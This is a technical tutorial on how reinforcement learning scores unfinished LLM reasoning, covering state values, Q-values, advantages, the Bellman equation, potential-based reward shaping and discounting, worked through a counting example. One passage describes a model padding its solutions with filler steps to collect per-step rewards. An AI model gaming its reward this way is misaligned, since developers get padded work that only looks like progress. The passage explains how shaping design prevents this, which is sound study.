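# State values, Q-values and discounted reward for scoring partial chains of reasoning

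## Reasoning as a sequence of decisions with one reward at the end

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On hard problems in mathematics or programming, current models usually write a long stretch of reasoning before giving an answer. Developers often want to score a solution while it is still unfinished, so that a search program can drop weak attempts early and a training algorithm can identify which parts of a long solution helped. In most systems, the score is a prediction of whether the solution will end in a correct answer.

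The theory behind these scores comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for what state comes next, a reward for each action, and a discount factor that sets how much a delayed reward counts. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Step-by-step reasoning fits this model well, and in some respects it is simpler to model than playing a game or controlling a robot.

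### Prefixes, steps and the policy

Suppose a model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, but the 16 multiples of 6 are in both groups, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. So far, the model has written only the 50 and the 33.

The question together with that writing is the prefix, or state, for which the usual letter is s. A prefix always contains the problem plus all the reasoning so far, and at the very start it is just the problem. A step, or action, is the next piece of text that the model adds, and its letter is a. In the example the model has two steps to choose from. Step a1 subtracts the 16 multiples of 6. Step a2 adds 50 and 33 to get 83, which counts every multiple of 6 twice. (A real model could write any number of other things at this point, but two options are enough to show how the scores work.)

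The policy, π, is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over next steps given a prefix. Suppose it picks a1 with probability π(a1 | s) = 0.6 and a2 with probability π(a2 | s) = 0.4.

The designer chooses how much text counts as one step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats each token as an action, which matches how the model generates text. In *Attention as a Compass* (2025), an action is a longer segment that makes sense as a unit, such as a sentence or a paragraph. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) allows anything in between and describes the trade-off. Single-token steps let a designer use the model's uncertainty at each token, but longer steps take far less computation to search and are easier for a person to read. Steps a1 and a2 are sentences.

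The two levels of description are consistent with each other. If a step consists of the tokens t1 to tm, its probability is the product of the token probabilities:

π(a | s) = π(t1 | s) × π(t2 | s, t1) × … × π(tm | s, t1, …, tm−1)

A three-token step whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Choosing sentences instead of tokens as steps doesn't change the probability of the finished text, but it does change the number of steps. A thirty-token sentence is either one step or thirty, which matters when a reward loses value with each step of delay.

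### The tree of possible continuations

Once the model has produced a step, the new prefix is the old prefix with that step appended. Transitions like this are called deterministic, and they are not the usual case in reinforcement learning. A robot that sends the same command to its motors twice may end up in two different places because a wheel slipped. With text, as Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness is in the policy. Two runs from the same prefix differ only because the model samples each token from a distribution.

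A rollout is a completion that the policy samples from a given prefix all the way to a final answer. It stops when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length. Several rollouts from one prefix share the text up to that point and then diverge, forming a tree. The root is the problem, each node is a prefix, each branch is a step, and each leaf is a finished solution. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (Wang, 2025) builds the tree by sampling several alternative steps at each point. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a method for training models with tree search, grows it by returning to a chosen prefix and sampling a new ending from there.

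Suppose 90% of the rollouts that go through a1 end in the correct answer, and that the successful ones need two further steps, one to work out 50 + 33 − 16 and one to state the answer. After a2 the model has written a wrong total, but it can still recover. It might test its method on the numbers from 1 to 10, notice that it has counted 6 twice, count the 16 multiples of 6, subtract 16 from 83, and then state 67. Suppose this recovery, which takes five further steps, happens in 20% of the rollouts that go through a2.

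| Step after s | How the rollout ends | Share of all rollouts from s | Further steps to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1: subtract the 16 multiples of 6 | correct | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | 2 |
| a1: subtract the 16 multiples of 6 | wrong | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | – |
| a2: add 50 and 33 to get 83 | repaired, correct | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 5 |
| a2: add 50 and 33 to get 83 | wrong | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | – |

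Each node of the tree has exactly one path leading to it from the root. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, attributes this to the fact that a prefix contains every token in order, so two different histories can never produce the same prefix. Deterministic transitions alone would not guarantee this. Chess is deterministic, but players can reach the same position by different orders of moves. Siboni's argument also covers models that use tools. If a model calls a search engine in the middle of a solution, the transition is no longer deterministic because the result may be unpredictable, but the result is added to the prefix like any other text, so the structure is still a tree.

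A model therefore cannot return to an earlier node by writing more. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rely on this in one of their proofs in *From r to Q*, and note that the proof would fail for decision processes in general. When a model writes that its total of 83 was a mistake, the mistake stays in the prefix and the correction comes after it, further from the root. A search program outside the model, however, can delete text and restart from an earlier prefix.

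A prefix that handles the multiples of 3 before the multiples of 2 is a separate node from the one in the example, though the mathematics is the same. Rollouts that start from the bare problem soon differ in wording and share no nodes after that, so each one gives direct evidence about very few prefixes that any other rollout will visit. One way around this is to merge nodes. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics by treating all prefixes in which the same numbers have appeared as a single state. This assumes that the numbers capture what matters, and it helps little in subjects where few numbers appear.

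*RL in Name Only?* (2025) disputes that this is a real sequence of decisions. It argues that, with deterministic transitions and the full history in every state, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, in which a program sees a situation, makes one choice and collects a reward. The one choice would be the whole response. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a related mismatch in how models are trained on human preferences, where the reward model treats the complete response as one action while the training algorithm computes values token by token.

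The objection is correct about the final reward, since a list of every complete response with its probability and reward would leave nothing out. But the decision whether to continue a partial solution depends on its chance of success, which in the example is 90% at one node and 20% at the node beside it. Calculating those figures from the list would require grouping the responses by their shared beginnings, which means rebuilding the tree.

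### Why an unfinished solution needs a prediction

The terminal reward, R, is given once, when the solution is complete. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and every earlier step receives zero. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives a typical token-level definition, in which the end-of-sequence token receives the reward for the whole response and every other token receives zero. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. The common setting for language models is γ = 1, which means no discounting.

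The reward comes only at the end for a practical reason. In most reasoning tasks, as Besta and colleagues observe, only the final answer can be compared with a known solution. A short program can check whether a model answered 67, but no equally simple check exists for the sentence "there are 33 multiples of 3, so next I should look at the overlap", which may be true without helping to reach the answer. Wang's set-up has intermediate rewards, positive for correct or meaningful steps and possibly negative for wrong or irrelevant ones, but then someone or something has to judge each step.

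A terminal reward also doesn't depend on the steps that led to the answer. Suppose a solution miscounts the multiples of 3 as 34 and the multiples of 6 as 17. The errors cancel, so 50 + 34 − 17 is still 67 and the solution earns the full reward.

Because the reward comes only at the end, every unfinished solution has a reward of zero so far, whether it is good or bad. The prefix that continues with a1 has earned the same amount as the prefix that continues with a2. They differ only in what is likely to happen next, so a useful score has to be a prediction.

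Calculating the chance of success exactly is impractical, because it would mean going through every possible continuation and adding up the probabilities of those that end correctly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different continuations of just ten tokens, and real solutions run to hundreds or thousands. Chen and colleagues call the true value intractable for this reason. They estimate it by sampling rollouts from the prefix and averaging their rewards, which becomes more accurate as the number of rollouts grows. This takes a lot of computation, because every rollout is a complete solution and a long chain of reasoning has many prefixes. Training a neural network to predict the chance of success directly from the text takes less. The network can predict a state value, which scores a prefix as it stands, or a Q-value, which scores a prefix together with a candidate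 next step.

### Where the idea came from

The idea came to reasoning models from board games. Early versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a policy network to propose moves and a value network to predict the winner from a given position. They also used rollouts, which are fast, random games played out from the current board (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts and relied on a single network that gave both the move probabilities and the probability of winning. The network learned to predict the probability of winning from the results of finished games, which were the only reward (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Because chess games can end in a draw, it predicted the expected outcome instead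 of the probability of winning, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied much the same idea to school mathematics. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, using labels that depended only on the final answer. By default the verifier made a prediction after every token, and the paper calls this a token-level value function. It learned more slowly than a verifier that judged only complete solutions, but ended up better. In one hand-picked example, the score falls as the solution goes on, and the prediction changes to incorrect once the solution gives a total of $64 instead of $88.

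Reasoning models now go back over their own work in writing, so a mistake in the prefix lowers the chance of a correct answer without ruling one out. Besta and colleagues infer from the output of one such model, Alibaba's QwQ, that its training data included examples of backtracking. In that work, which predates these models, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that language models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, and that a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. If that were still true, the chance of success after a2 would be close to zero.

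## State value, Q-value and advantage

The state value, V(s), is the average reward the policy earns when it continues from s, the prefix of an unfinished solution. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the average reward when step a comes next and the policy continues from there. The advantage, A(s, a), is the Q-value minus the state value. It measures how much better or worse step a is than the policy's average step at s.

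The general definitions allow a reward at every step. If a rollout from s consists of steps 0 to n, with rewards r0 to rn, then

V(s) = E[r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + … + γⁿrn | s]

Q(s, a) = E[r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + … + γⁿrn | s, a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

E means the average over rollouts that share whatever follows the vertical bar, which is the prefix for V and both the prefix and the next step for Q. When the only reward is R at the end, every term except the last is zero, and V(s) is the average of γⁿR. If R is either 1 or 0 and γ = 1, V(s) is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from s. The calculations below use γ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

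In the counting problem, averaging over the two possible steps gives V(s) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

| Next step | Probability | Q(s, a) | A(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1: subtract the 16 multiples of 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.62 = +0.28 |
| a2: add 50 and 33 to get 83 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.62 = −0.42 |

The advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each step: 0.6 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.42 = 0. Training algorithms make steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely.

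Unlike a Q-value, an advantage also adjusts for the difficulty of the problem. A Q-value of 0.9 is a good sign in the counting problem, but on a problem that the policy solves 98% of the time, a step with a Q-value of 0.9 has an advantage of −0.08 and is probably a mistake. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends advantages for this reason when comparing steps from different points in a solution or from different tasks.

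The scale of these values depends on the reward. Besta and colleagues' reasoning system, x1, uses +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A success probability of p then becomes a value of 2p − 1, so 0.62 becomes 0.24 and every advantage doubles. Without discounting, the order of the candidates stays the same.

### From a Q-value to the next state value

The sum in the definition of Q has two parts: the reward for step a itself, and everything that comes later. The later part is what the policy earns from the new prefix, s′, except that each reward arrives one step later than it would for someone starting at s′. Averaging over rollouts gives

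Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

This is a form of the Bellman equation, which is central to reinforcement learning. The average on the right covers the different states that could follow the same action. With ordinary text there is only one, namely s with a appended, so the average disappears and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′). If intermediate steps earn nothing, this becomes

Q(s, a) = γV(s′)

The Q-value of a step is therefore the state value of the prefix it produces, multiplied by γ. In the example with γ = 1, Q(s, a1) and V(s′), the value of the prefix s′ ending in a1, are both 0.9. Successful rollouts take two more steps after a1 and earn the reward on the second. With γ = 0.8, the reward is delayed by one step from s′, so V(s′) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It is delayed by two steps from s, so Q(s, a1) = 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.576, which is 0.8 × 0.72.

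The state value of a finished solution is zero by definition, whether its answer is right or wrong, because no step can follow it. The Bellman equation therefore gives the last step a Q-value of R.

### The argument for Q-value models

A value model is a trained network that predicts either state values or Q-values. Besta and colleagues argue for predicting Q-values, as x1 does. They say Q-values give a search program finer guidance because they evaluate individual actions, which state values don't. They add that Q-values suit Monte Carlo tree search, a method that repeatedly picks a promising branch of the tree, extends it and passes the new estimates back towards the root. The method usually keeps its statistics on the tree's edges, which represent actions. Besta and colleagues also note that at the final step a strict state value is zero, while a Q-value shows whether the answer is correct.

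The same paper shows that the two kinds of model are equivalent up to the factor γ, which weakens all of these reasons. A network that predicts Q(s, a) takes the prefix and the candidate step as input, and a network that predicts V(s′) takes the new prefix, which is the same text. Their training targets differ only by the factor γ, and multiplying every candidate's score by the same positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged. A search program with a state-value model would score the two new prefixes and get 0.9 and 0.2, so it could distinguish a1 from a2 even though V(s) = 0.62 doesn't.

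The point about edges fails for the same reason. Only one edge leads into each node below the root, so a number stored on the edge could be stored on the node instead, and x1 stores all its values in nodes. Besta and colleagues adapt the selection rule from AlphaZero, which stores values on edges, and shorten the notation from q(s, a) to q(s′) because the new prefix already identifies the action.

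The reason about the final step is sound if the state-value model follows the strict definition. Suppose a solution has reached 67 and only has to state it, with a 97% chance of success. A strict state-value model would give that prefix 0.97, then drop to 0 once the answer was stated. It would also give 0 to a finished solution with the answer 83, so it couldn't choose between finished solutions.

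But developers don't have to train the model that way, and Besta and colleagues don't recommend it. They label a finished solution with its reward, so the network learns to output a high number for answers that look correct and a low one for answers that look wrong. When the system is in use and has no answer key, they use this output in place of the reward and count the answer as correct if the output is at least 0.5. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 worked in much the same way. With these labels, the state-value model has the same information about the last step as the Q-value model.

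When γ is below 1, the equation V(s′) = Q(s, a)/γ fails at the last step, although Besta and colleagues state that it holds for every step. The last step has a Q-value of R, so the equation would give the finished solution the label R/γ, but they propose the label R. For a chain that is certain to succeed, with R = 1, the Q-values of the last three steps are γ², γ and 1, and the state values of the prefixes those steps produce are γ, 1 and 1. A state-value model therefore gives the same score just before and just after the last step. This matters only if a search program compares finished solutions with unfinished ones, and setting γ = 1 removes the discrepancy.

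The paper makes a more serious slip when it explains how to estimate Q-values from rollouts. It concludes that the estimated Q(s, a) equals the estimated V(s) for the same s, but by the Bellman equation Q(s, a) equals γV(s′). In the counting problem, the paper's conclusion would mean that the Q-values 0.9 and 0.2 both equal the state value, 0.62. The two estimates look the same when written out because each is an average of discounted rewards, but they average over different rollouts. Every rollout for Q(s, a) must begin with a, while those for V(s) can begin with any step the policy chooses. The slip may have arisen because the paper's notation gives the first action a separate index in each rollout, as if it could vary.

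An implementation that made this mistake would take the training labels for the prefixes ending in a1 and a2 from rollouts that started at s. Both labels would then have an expected value of 0.62, and the model would learn nothing about which step was better. Besta and colleagues give the correct relation a few lines later, in the passage on equivalence.

### Where the difference is real

V(s) and Q(s, a) differ whenever the available steps differ in quality, because V(s) depends on how likely the policy is to take each step at s. If training raised the probability of a1 from 0.6 to 0.9 and changed nothing else, both Q-values would stay the same, but V(s) would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. A program needs V(s) to decide whether a prefix is worth extending before it has sampled any next steps. To choose among sampled steps, it needs their Q-values or the state values of the prefixes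 they lead to.

When steps are single tokens, V and Q also differ in how much computation they take to score the possible next steps. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses both kinds of output layer, or head, on a language model. Each is a single linear layer on top of the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The V head outputs one number. The Q head outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary, so a single pass through the network scores every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, the Q head has 200 million weights and the V head has 4,000. A model with only a V head has to append each candidate token to the prefix and score the result separately, which in the simplest implementation takes 50,000 passes for every token it writes.

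In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs directly. They trained a network of about one billion parameters to steer a model of eight billion by raising the probability of tokens with high Q-values. One version took the prefix as input and scored every token in the vocabulary. The other took the prefix plus one candidate token and output a single number. After one round of training, the single-number version was slightly better, with 82.3% against 81.4% on GSM8K (school word problems) and 67.4% against 66.4% on MATH (harder competition problems). Zhou and colleagues suggest that it benefits from doing more computation per token, but they didn't test this, and the gap is only about a point.

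They also avoided most of the extra computation. Nearly all tokens in the vocabulary are very unlikely to come next, and in preliminary experiments scoring only the 20 most likely under the policy was enough. One additional pass can score all 20 together if the network can't use one candidate when it scores another. The speed advantage of a Q head is therefore smaller than one would expect from the figure of 50,000.

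When steps are as long as a sentence, no output layer could list every possible step, so the network has to take each candidate as input text. The Q-value model in x1 does this, taking the steps so far, including the new one, and outputting one number. A state-value model has the same inputs and outputs, so only the training labels determine which name is right.

Tool use can make the Q-value of a step differ from the state value of the prefix that follows it, whatever the architecture. If a tool's result is unpredictable, the same call can lead to several prefixes, so the average in the Bellman equation no longer reduces to the value of a single prefix. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) assumes that tool results are unpredictable in systems that research a question before they answer.

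Suppose a model can search for a formula. The search is equally likely to return a useful page, giving V(s′) = 0.9, or an irrelevant one, giving V(s′) = 0.3, so its Q-value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If deriving the formula by hand has a Q-value of 0.7, it is the better choice, even though a successful search would lead to a state with a higher value. After the search, V(s′) is the right score for deciding whether to continue, but judging the decision to search requires the Q-value, which averages over both outcomes.

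A state-value model could still score the text after the call is complete but before the result arrives. Its correct output there would be 0.6, the average over the possible results, which is also the Q-value of the call.

Some tools, such as calculators, always return the same result for the same input. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that all of an agent's tools are like this, with some exceptions, such as programs running in the background and two edits competing to change the same file. Oh and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for agents that talk to users or work on the web. They also point out that an agent often can't repeat an action to see other outcomes, since it can't unsend an email or restore a file it has deleted. This makes it impractical to estimate a Q-value the usual way, by averaging over many rollouts.

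The difference between Q-values and state values can appear even without tools if a designer defines an action as something other than text. In *Leveraging Constrained Monte Carlo Tree Search to Generate Reliable Long Chain-of-Thought* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the search chooses from a fixed list of instructions, such as to plan, check the work or write code. The model then writes several texts in response. Here the action is the instruction, and the text is its random outcome. The search therefore needs both scores, Q-values to pick the instruction and state values to pick the best of the resulting texts.

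With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 87.1% on nine sets of mathematics problems, while a 72-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution per problem averaged 85.4%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using two scores. The same process reward model estimates both, using one prompt for Q and another for V, so the scores may be far from the policy's true success rates.

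### Which policy a Q-value assumes

The values 0.9 and 0.2 apply when the model continues writing as it usually does. Much of reinforcement learning instead uses the optimal Q-value, which is the value if every later choice is the best possible one. For text with no discounting, the optimal Q-value is nearly useless as a score, because any unfinished solution with enough room left for a correction gets 1. After a2, for example, the best possible continuation corrects the double counting and ends with 67, so the optimal Q-value is 1, the same as after a1.

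Researchers usually avoid this by penalising the optimal policy for departing from a reference policy, which is typically the model before reinforcement learning. The size of the penalty depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and on a coefficient η. For deterministic text with one terminal reward, Zhou and colleagues give the resulting Q-value as

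Q*(s, a) = η ln E[exp(R/η) | s, a]

where the average is over rollouts from the reference policy. A large η makes departures expensive, and the result approaches the ordinary Q-value. As η approaches zero, departures become free, and the result approaches the best reward that any rollout could reach. With η = 0.1, the value that Zhou and colleagues use by default, a1 scores 0.99 and a2 scores 0.84. The order is unchanged but the gap is much smaller, because a policy that can improve will recover from a2 more often.

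The ranking of two branches can also reverse. Zhou and colleagues describe a choice between a left branch that always earns a reward of 0.1 and a right branch where the reference policy earns a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Q-values are 0.1 and 0.05, so the left branch looks better. With η = 0.1, the right branch scores 0.70, because a policy that is able to change can learn to find the good outcome. With η = 1, the right branch scores only 0.08, so the left branch is better again.

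In their experiments, steering with the optimal version was 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than steering with ordinary Q-values on both GSM8K and MATH. It also kept the model closer to the reference policy, with less than half the KL divergence in every case. In one case on MATH, steering with ordinary Q-values was slightly less accurate than no steering (24.9% against 25.4%).

Published work uses the letter Q for both quantities. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the Q-function as the expected reward under a refined version of the model's policy, while Besta and colleagues define it under the current policy. Both definitions are valid, but the same step can score 0.84 under one and 0.2 under the other.

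### Advantages along a chain of reasoning

If γ = 1, the text is deterministic and intermediate steps earn nothing, then Q(s, a) = V(s′), and the advantage of a step is the change in state value that it causes:

A(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s)

For the final step, R replaces V(s′). *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantity progress. The table below follows two rollouts that both end in the correct answer. The values 0.62, 0.90 after a1 and 0.20 after a2 come from the example, and the others are plausible numbers for illustration.

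| Rollout | Step | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a1 | subtract the 16 multiples of 6 | 0.90 | +0.28 |
| | work out 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| | state the answer | R = 1 | +0.03 |
| Through a2 | add 50 and 33 to get 83 | 0.20 | −0.42 |
| | test the method on the numbers 1 to 10 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| | notice that 6 has counted twice | 0.80 | +0.45 |
| | count the 16 multiples of 6 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
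| | subtract 16 from 83 to get 67 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| | state the answer | R = 1 | +0.03 |

The advantages add up to +0.38 in both rollouts because the sum telescopes. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final reward and the starting value remain. The total is always R − V(s), here 1 − 0.62 for a success and 0 − 0.62 for a failure. The sum therefore distinguishes rollouts from s only by their outcome. The individual advantages show where the gains and losses occurred. The rollout through a2 lost most of its chance of success at the first step and regained it mainly at the step that identified the error.

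With discounting, the advantage of an intermediate step is γV(s′) − V(s). The sum of the advantages telescopes only if each one is multiplied by the discount for its position, which gives A0 + γA1 + … + γⁿAn = γⁿR − V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

When tool results are random, an action's advantage can differ from the observed change in value. Suppose V(s) = 0.5 before a search for a formula, and the search has a Q-value of 0.6. Its advantage is then +0.1, but the observed change is either +0.4 or −0.2, depending on which page comes back, so most of the change is due to chance.

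Setlur and colleagues argue that a search program should use advantages as well as Q-values. Their example is a beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only a fixed number of the best. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 but starts from a weaker prefix. Ranking by Q-value keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one, because a Q-value reflects the quality of the prefix as well as that of the step.

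That alone doesn't make the ranking wrong. If the policy has to finish the solution from one of these prefixes, the one with the higher Q-value is still the better choice. Ranking only by advantage would favor a prefix whose value rose from 0.1 to 0.3 over one that stayed at 0.9. The argument for advantages is about exploration, where the aim is to keep lines of reasoning that may improve further. Setlur and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the advantage to the Q-value instead of replacing the Q-value.

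### Adding changes in value to the reward

Advantages show where a solution improved, so a developer might use them as extra rewards during training. Some extra rewards, however, encourage a model to pad its solutions. Suppose a developer rewards every step with the state value of the prefix it produces. A model that has reached a value of 0.9 could then write ten filler sentences that leave its chances unchanged and collect an extra reward of 9, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

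Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, which they call a potential. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if Φ is a poor guide. With γ = 1 and Φ = V, F is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for each filler sentence.

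In the proof, the discounted sum of the extra rewards over a rollout again telescopes to a term for the final state minus Φ for the starting state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if the final term is zero, every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. This constant shift can't change which policy is best. Each optimal Q-value at a state s also falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions there stays the same.

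*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that this is the only kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, that is safe without further assumptions about the decision process. For any other kind, the altered reward makes a worse policy look optimal in at least one process.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual moves around a loop can still earn positive extra rewards under the theorem, and only the discounted total is the same for every policy. A chain of text has no loops, since a prefix never recurs, but a model could make a mistake and then correct it. The correction in the rollout through a2 earns a large positive reward, but this only makes up for the earlier loss, so the model gains nothing by making mistakes on purpose.

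For solutions of finite length, the potential of every finished solution has to be zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ. The strict state value meets the condition, but a value model trained to score finished solutions by their correctness does not, so a developer who uses one as a potential has to replace its final output with zero. Otherwise, with γ = 1, that output is added to the total reward. Leaving out the constant for the starting state, a wrong answer that the model scores at 0.95 would receive a total of 0.95, almost as much as the 1.1 for a correct answer that it scores at 0.1.

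The guarantee covers which policies are optimal, not whether or how quickly training finds one. The extra reward can also be redundant. Setlur and colleagues note that adding the current policy's own advantages to its training signal gives the same update as using the final reward alone. They therefore take the advantages from a different policy and credit each step with only its own advantage, not those of later steps. The terms then no longer cancel, so the extra signal can change what the model learns, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

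## Discounted future reward over reasoning steps

When γ is below 1, a correct answer is worth less the more steps the model needs to reach it. Most of the calculations above used γ = 1, so they ignored solution length. How much discounting changes the score depends on what counts as a step and on the rewards assigned to success and failure.

### From a sum of rewards to a single term

Number the steps of a solution and let T be the number of the last one. The model adds step aₜ to the prefix sₜ, which produces the prefix sₜ₊₁. Since every reward except R is zero, the sum that defines the state value reduces to a single term:

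V(sₜ) = E[γ^(T−t)R | sₜ]

T stays inside the average because rollouts from the same prefix can have different lengths. If the next step is also the last, T − t is 0 and the reward is not discounted.

The Q-value has the same exponent, but it averages only over rollouts that begin with aₜ:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[γ^(T−t)R | sₜ, aₜ]

For V(sₜ₊₁) the exponent is one less, which is why Q(sₜ, aₜ) = γV(sₜ₊₁).

In the counting problem, a successful solution needs two more steps after a1 (subtracting the multiples of 6) and five more after a2 (adding 50 and 33 to get 83). With γ = 0.9, the scores change as follows.

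| Score | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s, a1) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729 |
| Q(s, a2) | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9⁵ = 0.118 |
| V(s) | 0.62 | 0.6 × 0.729 + 0.4 × 0.118 = 0.485 |
| A(s, a1) | +0.28 | +0.244 |
| A(s, a2) | −0.42 | −0.367 |

Without discounting, the Q-value of a1 is 4.5 times that of a2. With γ = 0.9, the ratio rises to about 6.2 because the repair after a2 takes three steps longer.

Researchers number the steps differently, so the same quantity appears with different exponents. Besta and colleagues use the convention above. Yang and colleagues number each reward one higher than the step that earned it, so their last step is T − 1. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, start counting at 1 and write τ for the last step of the solution. All three conventions give γ² for the successful rollout through a1, which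 has three steps including a1.

| Source | First step | Last step | Exponent at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besta and colleagues | 0 | T = 2 | T − t = 2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0 | T − 1 = 2 | T − t − 1 = 2 |
| Ayoub and colleagues | 1 | τ = 3 | τ − 1 = 2 |

These are easy to mix up. In describing their system x1, Besta and colleagues use Q(sₜ) for the Q-value of the step that led to sₜ. That value is γV(sₜ), but their formula gives γV(sₜ₊₁), which would be right only for the step taken after sₜ. Since a finished solution has a strict state value of zero, the formula would give zero to every prefix one step from the end, however promising. The paper's search algorithm uses the correct relation. It updates a node by taking a weighted average of the estimates for the next nodes and multiplying it by γ once.

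With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 or 0, V(sₜ) is the probability of success. Ayoub and colleagues add that the success must come within the maximum length. If the model had room for only five steps after s, it could not finish the repair that begins with a2, which takes six steps in all. V(s) would then be 0.54 instead of 0.62, even without discounting.

### Chance of success and length in one number

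With a reward of 1 or 0, failed rollouts contribute nothing, so the discounted score is a product:

Q(s, a) = (probability of success) × (average of γ^(T−t) over the successful rollouts)

Suppose a search program has to choose between two candidate steps. After candidate A, the model succeeds 80% of the time and needs four more steps. After candidate B, it succeeds 90% of the time but needs eight more.

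| γ | Candidate A: 0.8 × γ⁴ | Candidate B: 0.9 × γ⁸ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.387 | A |
| 0.95 | 0.652 | 0.597 | A |
| 0.99 | 0.768 | 0.830 | B |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |

The order changes at γ ≈ 0.971, where γ⁴ = 0.8/0.9. At γ = 0.95, B would need a 98.2% success rate to make up for its four extra steps.

Neither the program nor its user can tell from a discounted score how likely the answer is to be correct without also knowing how many steps are left. A score of 0.652 could belong to candidate A, or to a candidate that finishes the solution immediately and is right 65.2% of the time.

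For values of γ close to 1, Ayoub and colleagues separate the two parts approximately. If p is the probability of success and L is the average number of steps in successful solutions, the discounted score at the start of a problem is about

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

The first term is accuracy, and length is a small deduction from it. A and B have four and eight remaining steps, which correspond to L − 1. At γ = 0.95, the approximation gives 0.64 for A and 0.54 for B. The exact values are 0.652 and 0.597, so the approximation is already rough for B. The paper's bound on the error grows with the square of the maximum length. For a maximum of 1,000 steps, it guarantees an error below 1 only if 1 − γ is less than about 0.0014.

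The approximation depends only on average length, but the exact score also depends on how much the length varies. Suppose one candidate always succeeds in exactly 10 further steps, and another always succeeds in either 1 or 19, with equal probability. Both average 10. At γ = 0.9 the first scores 0.35 and the second scores 0.52, because the second gains more from its short solutions than it loses from its long ones. At γ = 0.999 both score 0.990.

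### Steps and tokens

The exponent counts steps, and the designer decides what a step is. After a1, the model works out 50 + 33 − 16 and then states the answer. If the designer merged those two steps into one, Q(s, a1) at γ = 0.9 would rise from 0.729 to 0.81, even though the text would not change.

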